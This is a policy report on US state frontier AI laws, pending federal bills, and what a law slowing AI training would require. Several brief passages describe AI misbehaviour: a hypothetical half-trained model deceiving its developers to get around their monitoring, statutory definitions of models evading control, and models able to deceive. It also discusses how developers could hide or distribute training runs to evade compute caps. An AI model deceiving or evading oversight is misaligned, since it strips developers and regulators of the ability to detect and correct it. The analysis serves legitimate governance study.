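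Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on the whole industry. Suppose American developers would otherwise double their computing power in a year, with 5% of the new capacity in the state that imposes the freeze. If half of that 5% moves elsewhere on time and the rest does not open that year, developers end the year with 1.975 times their original computing power instead of 2 times. At the same rate of growth, they make up the difference in about a week, or about two weeks if none of the capacity moves.

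These figures may understate New York's importance. Its grid operator was reviewing 24 data center proposals totaling 9,000 megawatts, according to Gadget Review's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year*. The average proposal was for 375 megawatts, more than twice what the imaginary training run would need, though developers may never build many of them. WAMC (2026) reported that Hochul's critics said her order would drive investment out of the state. If they are right, New York would lose jobs and tax revenue, and the training would happen elsewhere.

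The more states adopt a freeze, the harder it becomes for developers to build in another state. A national ban like S. 4214 would rule out every state. It would also bar operators from upgrading existing data centers, which would probably stop them from replacing old chips with faster ones. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips for AI data centers or large-scale training to countries without comparable laws, making it harder for American developers to build abroad. Even then, the hypothetical run could go ahead on existing chips. A run ten times as large would need 1,000 days on the same 100,000 chips, unless the developer could take over more of the country's existing computers. A national ban would therefore slow the growth of training runs much more than it would slow the runs developers can already do.

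### Restraining training or its side effects

The votes in Maine and New York show that legislators are willing to stop part of the AI industry from building, at least for a year or so, but they are weak evidence that legislators are willing to restrain training. Roll calls don't record motives, and some members may have been worried about AI but found electricity bills easier to campaign on. But a legislature that mainly wanted to slow AI would have had little reason to exempt data centers already under construction, as New York's did.

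The conditions for ending a moratorium help show its motive. Sen. Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, supports one in Georgia that would lift for projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, don't pollute and don't depend on secret deals, according to Newsweek. A data center that met those terms could train a model of any size. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would keep their moratorium until the government also had to approve AI products before release, so cheap, clean electricity would not be enough to end it. The measures states have voted on are much closer to Warnock's proposal. The chip measures are more clearly aimed at restraining training itself, but they target training in China and are motivated by rivalry.

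## What the enacted state laws require and leave free

As of early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have laws regulating the developers of frontier models, and Connecticut has one protecting employees who report dangers at those companies. None of the four is known to let an official stop a training run or forbid the release of a finished model. But California's and New York's legislatures had each first passed a stronger bill that would have outlawed releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

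### The four laws

| Law | Final floor votes | In force from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 (September 2025) | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Passed Senate January 28 and Assembly March 11, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | Senate 52–5, House unanimous (May 2026) | January 1, 2027, with some main duties from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
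| Connecticut, S.B. 5 | Senate 32–4, House 131–17 (2026) | In stages from October 2026 | Depends on the state's unfair-trade law |

California's vote counts come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which also shows that the state Senate passed an earlier draft 37–0. New York's dates come from BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). For Illinois, *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) gives the Senate count, and Varona's *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (2026) reports the unanimous House vote.

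Connecticut's vote margins are poor evidence of what its legislators think about frontier AI. The 74-page act also regulates companion chatbots and the use of AI in employment decisions (Hunton, 2026). Its section on frontier developers forbids them to punish staff who report catastrophic risks and requires them to tell staff about their rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Large developers must also set up an internal reporting process by January 1, 2027. These requirements don't limit the size of the models a company can train.

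### Who has to comply, and with what

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, use the same two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois uses the same revenue figure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

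Because of the revenue test, a startup that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little could train one of the largest models in the world without being a large frontier developer. In California and New York it would have to publish a short report when it released the model, report serious incidents, and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not need a safety framework, and the fines in the table apply only to large developers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead set a threshold of $100 million spent on training compute, so it would have covered such a startup once it had trained its model.

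Large developers have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. Both laws define that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights from theft, and reviews risks before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The ten subjects do not include how the company decides whether to train a model.

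The attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the laws give some force to voluntary promises. If a framework committed the company to suspend training once a model could help build a biological weapon, continuing to train would be a violation. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

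Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Such an audit may catch a company that has ignored its own framework, but it does not assess whether the company should have trained the model.

### A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue in 2026, which has trained frontier models before, plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP at an existing data center in New York State. The run would use 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, at the same speed and utilization. It would start on January 4, 2027, and take 289 days.

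| When | What the company must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run starts | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Before the run starts | Have a safety framework on its website | The public |
| February 1, when the run passes 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing | |
| About every three months | Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services and the New York office |
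| After a critical safety incident | Report it within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California | The same two offices |
| October 20, when training ends | Nothing | |
| By the day of release | Publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments | The public |

Illinois' disclosure requirement also begins on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The run would be over before those later duties took effect.

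New York's disclosure statement most resembles a training license, but nothing in the amended act lets the office reject a filing because the planned model is too large or too dangerous. The act bars large frontier developers from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The office may ask for more information and could presumably return an incomplete form.

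If the company never filed, the office could, after a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day, or about $289,000 for the whole run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $1.4 billion. Even the largest fine in the act, $3 million for a repeated violation, is about 0.2% of that. The company could also delay filing by training the model outside New York, because the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

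Suppose that in March the half-trained model deceives its developers to get around their monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under both laws, this is a critical safety incident that the company must report. California and New York officials can read the report and share it with other parts of government, but they cannot use either act to order the company to suspend the run while they investigate.

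The company might not have to report the same behavior if it occurred on January 23, the twentieth day. Both laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and training would have used only about 7 × 10²⁵ by then. A regulator could argue that the planned total should count, as it does in the definition of a frontier developer. But under California's law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the threshold, which favors the literal reading.

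The two frontier laws also give nobody the power to veto a release. A company can publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, so officials may get no time to read it beforehand. If the report disclosed an alarming test result, the company could still release the model unless its own framework ruled that out. The attorneys general could sue afterward for a false statement or a missing document, but the two laws provide only for fines in such cases. The attorneys general might also try to stop a release under an older, more general law, because both acts leave other legal duties in place.

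### What lawmakers said the laws were for

Neither S.B. 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains a clause disclaiming any intention to slow or limit training. Because both are silent on the subject, neither is an explicit decision to leave training alone.

The legislative findings give some idea of the laws' purpose. California's begin with the state's lead in AI and the technology's benefits, and say the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Both states declare an intention "to create more transparency", in nearly identical passages, and add that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in development and deployment. Neither law turns that finding into a general duty of care.

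S.B. 53 would even increase the supply of computing power. If the legislature provides funding, the law sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access. The law also stops cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where several of these companies have offices, probably could not require a halt to training on safety grounds.

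The politicians who promoted the laws were more explicit about growth. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described guardrails that would build trust "while also continuing to spur innovation". Illinois Governor JB Pritzker spoke of "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Governors say such things about most business regulation, so the quotations are only mild evidence of how either governor would respond to a bill that actually restricted training.

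Some in the industry thought even requiring disclosure went too far. Fitzgerald's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* quotes a vice president of the Software & Information Industry Association as saying that S.B. 53 risked "stifling frontier model development". The final text seems unlikely to do that, since a company can comply with it and still train as much as it likes.

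### The release ban that New York passed and repealed

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed both chambers on June 12, 2025. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model committing serious crimes on its own. The attorney general could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the amounts in the present law. A court could also have issued an injunction to keep a model off the market.

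This was weaker than a release license, because the developer would have judged the risk first and the state would have had to go to court to overrule the developer. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* still criticized the bill for giving the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. A judge would have made the final decision, but a company might well have delayed a release rather than fight the state over a phrase no court had yet interpreted.

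The ban did not apply to training, because the bill's definition of "deploy" made an exception for training or developing the model. The bill's title refers to "the training and use" of frontier models, which may be why people remember it as stricter than it was. Internal use for other purposes did count as deployment, but it no longer does under the amended act.

The exception for training was also narrower than the one for evaluation. It covered training "the frontier model", while the evaluation exception covered "the frontier model or other frontier models". On a literal reading, a company that used a finished model to help build its successor would have been deploying the finished model, and the state could have tried to stop it if the risk was unreasonable. A court might have rejected that reading, but if it had agreed, the act could have indirectly slowed some training at companies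 that rely on AI for much of their research.

An earlier draft came closer to regulating training directly. Open States' *S 6953* (2025) dates that draft to June 3 and the version the legislature voted on to June 9. The June 3 draft required a company to adopt a safety protocol "before training" a model that would make it a large developer, and to send the state a copy. It also required annual independent audits and included harm from a developer's "creation" of a model in its definition of critical harm. The June 9 version dropped all of these provisions, so neither chamber voted on them. Even the requirement to act before training only made the company file a document, which nobody had to approve.

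Gov. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her signing memo, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In January, Andrew Gounardes, the act's Senate sponsor, introduced a new bill that replaced the entire original article with a close copy of California's law. It removed the release ban, the injunctions and the larger fines. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026.

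The original act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. Gounardes announced the signing on December 19 in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). If Hochul signed the act that day, it would have taken effect on March 19, eight days before she signed the replacement. New York may therefore technically have had a ban on unreasonably risky releases for about a week, though there is no known attempt to enforce it.

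### California's S.B. 1047

California had reached a similar point in 2024, when its legislature passed S.B. 1047 by roughly three to one in each chamber. The bill barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. It also required developers to be able to shut the model down completely.

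S.B. 1047 went further on training than New York's bill. Its final text would have required a developer to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and a shutdown capability that could stop the training run itself, all before starting to train a covered model.

Still, the company could have met those conditions without waiting for an official to approve its protocol. Unlike a training halt or a compute cap, S.B. 1047 would have regulated how companies train models, not whether they may train them. The bill did not limit the number of operations, so a developer that had prepared properly could have trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, or a hundred times that.

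Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and that it did not cover smaller models, which could be just as dangerous. The second objection could support a broader law as easily as a weaker one, but an analysis by the California State Assembly described the later S.B. 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach". CSIS reported that the shutdown requirement had little support among the people and companies involved and has not returned in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

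### How close these votes came to restraint on training

The votes on S.B. 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act are the strongest evidence that American legislators will vote for more than disclosure. Majorities in both chambers of the California and New York legislatures approved bans on releasing certain models, and New York's would have been enforceable by court order. Two of the New York bill's 13 Senate sponsors, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were Republicans.

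The legislators may not have meant much by it. "Unreasonable risk" is a phrase almost anyone can support, and a member may have assumed that no company would admit to creating one. Some may have voted for the RAISE Act mainly as a requirement to have a safety plan, which is how Gounardes' office presented it when it passed. But both bills faced serious industry opposition, and the companies' lobbyists evidently thought the obligations would matter.

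Neither vote meets the strict test for a vote on pausing or capping training. New York's bill exempted training, and California's S.B. 1047 set conditions that a developer could satisfy by itself. S.B. 1047 is still the closest any US legislature is known to have come, because it made some training runs unlawful until the developer had taken precautions. Turning it into a licensing bill would have required giving an official the power to refuse permission to train. That short addition would have greatly changed the bill's effect, and no floor vote shows how many of its supporters would have accepted it.

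In both California and New York, the legislature passed a ban on dangerous releases and the governor blocked it. The later votes for milder laws are much weaker evidence of what legislators prefer. Newsom had already vetoed California's stronger bill when the Assembly passed S.B. 53 by 59–7, and New York's legislators approved their amendments to honor a bargain with a governor who could have vetoed the whole act. A member who wanted the ban had good reason to vote yes in either state.

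Gounardes seems to have been dissatisfied with the result. In May 2026, less than two months after Hochul signed the amendments, he introduced a bill to require third parties to verify developers' compliance, according to Smith Moses (2026). The new bill, which was in committee in July, would restore something like the audits that were dropped from his earlier bill in June 2025. It would not empower anyone to refuse permission for a training run.

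## What a slowdown law would need, and how far enacted law falls short

A slowdown law could be one sentence saying that nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. But a developer could get around it by hiding the run, moving it abroad, paying the fine, or waiting a few years until the same model took fewer operations to train. Most of the other provisions in a slowdown law are meant to prevent these workarounds.

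One of the most detailed published designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would bind countries, but a national law would need many of the same parts. The treaty would halt development rather than just slow it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that this difference matters little because a government needs largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI as to halt it. He concedes that a government content with less certainty, such as one that relied on lawsuits or company reports, would have less use for that machinery.

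### The parts and the reasons for them

A law must first define which training runs it covers, in terms a developer can check before starting. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The table lists those four by lead author (Scher's is the MIRI draft) and shows how their limits apply to the imaginary run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips for 100 days.

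| Lead author | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above | What happens to the imaginary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | It breaks the limit after 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | It breaks the limit on its third day |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ per second | The computer is ten times too fast |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ per second | It needs a license or monitoring, and the computer is exactly at the speed limit |

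The limits on total compute differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI chose a low one because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and it thinks setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Its limit would have ruled out training some models already in use when the draft appeared in November 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The limits on speed give a government time to notice a violation. A computer at Miotti's speed limit, running at 40% utilization, would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁷ operations.

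The restriction has to apply before training because a finished model is much harder to control. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models fit on a portable drive, at about one terabyte, and a company that deleted its copy could not prove that no others existed. Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to monitor nearly everyone who owns a few good chips, rather than the limited number of very large sites where such models are trained.

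To do even that much, the government needs to know who has large computing clusters. The MIRI draft would ban keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilization, they would take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, and about five years to perform 10²⁴, the level it prohibits. A single hidden cluster of that size therefore poses little threat to the prohibition. By the same reasoning, a law with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could exempt clusters of up to 1,600 chips, and so most universities and small firms.

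Tracking on this scale is feasible mainly because few factories make advanced chips and most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold. But smugglers leave no records, and armed forces may refuse to let anyone count the chips at secret sites.

Inspectors could know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. In the imaginary run, the developer reaches 10²⁶ FLOP on day 29. It could tell the government that it had stopped on day 28 and had used the chips to serve customers since then. From the outside, the data center would look much the same either way. Inspectors therefore need a way to tell training from inference, which is the running of a finished model. Under the MIRI draft, they would start with constant physical access to the chips while engineers worked on tamper-resistant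 monitoring built into them. If countries trusted neither method, Barnett's last resort is to cut the power and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also end the income from existing models.

An official must be able to order a training run stopped within days. If the government first had to win a six-month lawsuit, the 100-day run would end before the judgment. The law can let the developer appeal, but the run must stay suspended during the appeal.

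A penalty deters a company only if the company expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. If an illegal run would be worth $5 billion and the government had a one-in-four chance of detecting it, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion. If thorough inspections raised the chance of detection to 95%, a fine of about $5.3 billion would be enough. The largest fine in the state frontier laws is $3 million. Since no company can pay more than it has, a law may also need to threaten executives with prison.

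A cap on training does not limit how a company uses the models it already has. If those models can do AI research, the company can run thousands of copies to look for more efficient training methods, and the models it can train under the cap will improve faster. A slowdown law therefore needs to cover internal use, at least where AI does research with little human involvement.

A halt could work without any condition for ending, but it would then be a permanent ban, whatever anyone learned about safety later. A fixed end date would allow a sudden jump when the halt expired. Suppose that during a two-year pause, the size of the largest available computer doubles each year and training efficiency triples each year. When the pause ends, developers can immediately use 4 × 9 = 36 times as much effective compute. It would be safer to raise the limit in steps as evidence of safety comes in.

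Finally, a slowdown law would need to account for AI development in other countries. The MIRI draft estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. According to Roll Call, Rep. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A law could address this objection by taking effect only once other countries adopted similar limits, but then any major country could prevent the American pause by refusing to join. A law could also start the pause at once and direct the government to negotiate, but if the talks failed, American companies could lose their lead.

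### How a fixed cap loses its effect

Training methods keep improving, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that efficiency triples annually. One year after a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP takes effect, developers could train a model within it that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To keep its original effect, the cap would have to fall to 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ FLOP after *t* years, which is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years.

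Three is the low end of current estimates, which Barnett gives as 3 to 60 times a year. That range is too wide to put much confidence in any single number, so the table shows both ends and an arbitrary value in between.

| Time since the cap took effect | Efficiency grows 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
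| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ | 2.2 × 10³¹ |

Each entry is the number of operations that would be needed today to match a model trained at the cap. At the slowest rate, developers could legally match the imaginary run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after about 14 months, and at the fastest in under four months. The cap also becomes harder to police, because a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²² after about eight years at the slowest rate and a little over two at the fastest. Sixteen chips can do 10²² operations in 18 days.

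Even so, a fixed cap would slow developers down, because it removes the gains from building larger computers. If the compute in the largest runs would otherwise grow fourfold each year and efficiency triples each year, developers make a twelvefold yearly gain without the cap and a threefold gain with it. Measured in doublings, progress continues at about 44% of its former pace. If efficiency instead grows 60-fold each year, progress continues at about 75% of that pace. The actual slowdown might be larger, since researchers often need big experiments to find better methods, and a cap would rule out the biggest.

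A slowdown law therefore needs either a formula in the statute that lowers its threshold or an agency that can change the number. Lowering the threshold will eventually stop working, because the relevant models will fit on computers too small for anyone to inspect. Barnett concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some limits on AI research itself.

Limits on frontier AI research would be intrusive. Governments could keep track of the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work, but this would fail if those people moved to an uncooperative country or if AI took over the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on how to verify such limits could also serve as a guide to evading them. In the United States, a ban on publishing results would almost certainly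 face a First Amendment challenge.

### Other objections to compute caps

Some critics expect developers to get around a cap by spreading one run over many small sites. With perfect coordination, a hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips each could do 10²⁴ operations in 18 days, although slow connections between them would make the run much slower. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. All three would make enforcement more expensive or invasive, and a skilled evader might disguise the traffic. The objection is weaker against a higher cap, because reaching 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take 10,000 such clusters.

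A model can also become more capable after training if it spends longer on each problem, as "reasoning" models do. A cap on training compute doesn't limit this. Barnett replies that running models this way at a dangerous scale may require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That is plausible for now but will become less so as chips get cheaper. Additional training of an existing model is easier to cover, and the MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for it.

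The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the individual model a "decidedly suboptimal regulatory target" because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. A developer could keep each model under the cap and connect them. Lawmakers could count the total compute of all the models in a system, or regulate companies according to how much they spend on AI.

Another question is whether a cap is worth its drawbacks. MIRI itself lists lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, losses for industry and investors, and some added risk of authoritarian abuse. MIRI argues in its draft that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or who thinks safety research needs access to ever more capable models, could accept all the technical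 arguments and still oppose a cap.

### What the pending federal bills would do

The blogger thezvi described an older domestic design in *RTFB*, a model bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy that combined hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers. The federal proposals of late 2026 each contain some parts of a slowdown law, and one of them would itself halt training.

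That is Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the bill would also permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. A new cabinet-level agency would write the rules that end the pause, review developers' plans and approve releases. It would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

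The bill's weak point is its test for which systems to ban. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some people would say that the best models of 2026 already meet the first definition. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, something today's models can already do. A strict regulator could therefore outlaw existing products, while a lenient one might never find anything to ban. Better training methods don't make a test based on ability less effective, as they do a compute threshold, but a developer may discover only after training that it has broken the law.

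The condition for ending the pause is also loose. The pause ends once the agency has rules meant to ensure "safe and secure" development, so an administration that disliked the pause could end it by quickly issuing lenient rules.

The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft from Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, leaves more decisions to officials. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed third parties.

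The clause that could lead to a compute cap would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, make developers "specify" and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on inputs, which could include compute. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to mean it could effectively ban fully automated AI research. The word "specify" leaves open whether CAISI could reject a limit that is too loose. If it could, the clause would give it real power to slow training; otherwise, the clause would be closer to the state laws, under which developers write their own safety frameworks.

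Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt dangerous models would begin almost immediately. In that time, a developer could complete five 100-day training runs, and training efficiency would improve by a factor of about 5 at the slowest estimated rate and about 465 at the fastest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "built to adapt", and CAISI would need to revise any compute figure Congress had chosen at the outset.

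Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require a license to release a model but would not restrict training. Independent organizations would do the verification.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to classify because Rep. Trahan has revised it. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three regulatory bills, with no binding federal safety standards but a power to block dangerous models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the July version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would have lasted up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could have renewed a final order only after making a new finding. The Secretary would also have had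 to justify the order at a hearing.

This power could have stopped a training run, so a floor vote on the July version would arguably have met the strict test for a vote on restraint. But it was poorly suited to slowing the whole industry, because the Secretary would have had to find an imminent danger in one developer's model, and a steady rise in the abilities of every company's models might never qualify. The summary also says the Commerce Department could "increase" the compute threshold by rule but mentions no power to lower it, which a slowdown law would need. Penalties for defying an order were stiffer than in the states, at up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million over a 90-day order, with criminal liability for willful violations.

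The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Reps. George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would only have the government gather information. CAISI would track how well AI systems do AI research on their own, and federal evaluators could ask for companies' internal figures, such as how much development work happens without human review. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The bill would supply one such tool, because a regulator would need to measure capabilities before it could limit how fast they grow.

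Other proposals add smaller pieces:

- Besides creating a recall power, Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Homeland Security's orders would be for systems that can cause catastrophic harm, not for training runs above a certain size.
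- Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 would have officials draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to the bill text on Congress.wiki. Congress would then need to pass another law to adopt the plan.
- Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September.

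### The distance between current law and a slowdown

The table compares the state frontier laws and five federal bills, as of early December 2026, with the parts a slowdown law would need. "None known" means the bill's summary or press descriptions mention no such provision. The FRONTIER column is based on the July version.

| Part | State laws | Sanders–Casar | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER (July) | Self-Improving AI Monitoring |
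|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear threshold | Yes, 10²⁶ FLOP | Partly, by ability | None known | None known | Yes, 10²⁶ FLOP | None known |
| Ban or license before training | No | Yes | Partly, if CAISI sets bounds | No | No | No |
| Register of large clusters | No | None known | None known | None known | None known | No |
| Inspection | Partly, audits in Illinois | Yes | Yes | Partly, by outside verifiers | Partly, by outside verifiers | Partly, data requests |
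| Power to order a stop | No | Yes | In emergencies | Release only | In emergencies | No |
| Penalties above the gain from cheating | No | Yes | Civil penalties, size not known | None known | Partly | No |
| Way to tighten the limit | None known | Yes, since it tests ability | Yes | None known | No, only to loosen it | No |
| Coverage of internal use | Partly, reports | Yes | Yes | None known | In emergencies | Partly, data requests |
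| Condition for ending | None | Yes, but loose | None known | None known | Orders expire | None |
| Link to other countries | No | Partly, a duty to seek agreements | None known | None known | None known | No |

A law without a ban, license or stop order cannot slow anyone down, and the state laws have none of these. They do define a frontier model, and a stronger law could reuse that definition. A legislature could write a ban on training above 10²⁶ FLOP in a paragraph, although a single state's ban would mostly move the work to other states.

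A register of computing clusters would take much more work, and none of the bills in the table appears to create one. Under Sanders and Casar's bill or the SAFE AI Act, officials would have good access to the companies they already knew about but no obvious way to find a large training run that a company had not reported.

The law that many safety advocates have asked for would not be a slowdown law either. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. At a minimum, they asked for mandatory government standards, independent evaluations, and the right of states to go further. Congress could grant all of these requests and still let developers that met the standards train models of any size.

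## Two explanations for the missing vote: lack of support or control of the agenda

The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders asked for binding safety standards but not for a limit on training. If even safety groups often don't ask for a halt, the simplest explanation for the missing vote is that hardly any legislators want a halt. The other explanation is agenda control, the power of chamber leaders and committee chairs to decide what members vote on. A halt might then have many supporters who never get to vote for it.

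### Who has put their name to a halt

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had two named sponsors at its launch, Sanders and Casar, out of 535 members of Congress. Earlier that month, Axios had called its support unclear because the sponsors had not released the full text. Members cannot cosponsor a bill before someone files it, but they can endorse it publicly. By early December, no long list of such endorsements had appeared.

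| Measure | Main effect | Sponsors, including the lead | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training halt, then a release license | 2 (September 2026) | An independent and a Democrat |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, House version | Stop to data center construction | 15 (August 2026) | All Democrats |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency, audits, emergency orders | 6 (September 2026) | Three from each party |
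| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Compulsory testing | At least 3 | Both parties |

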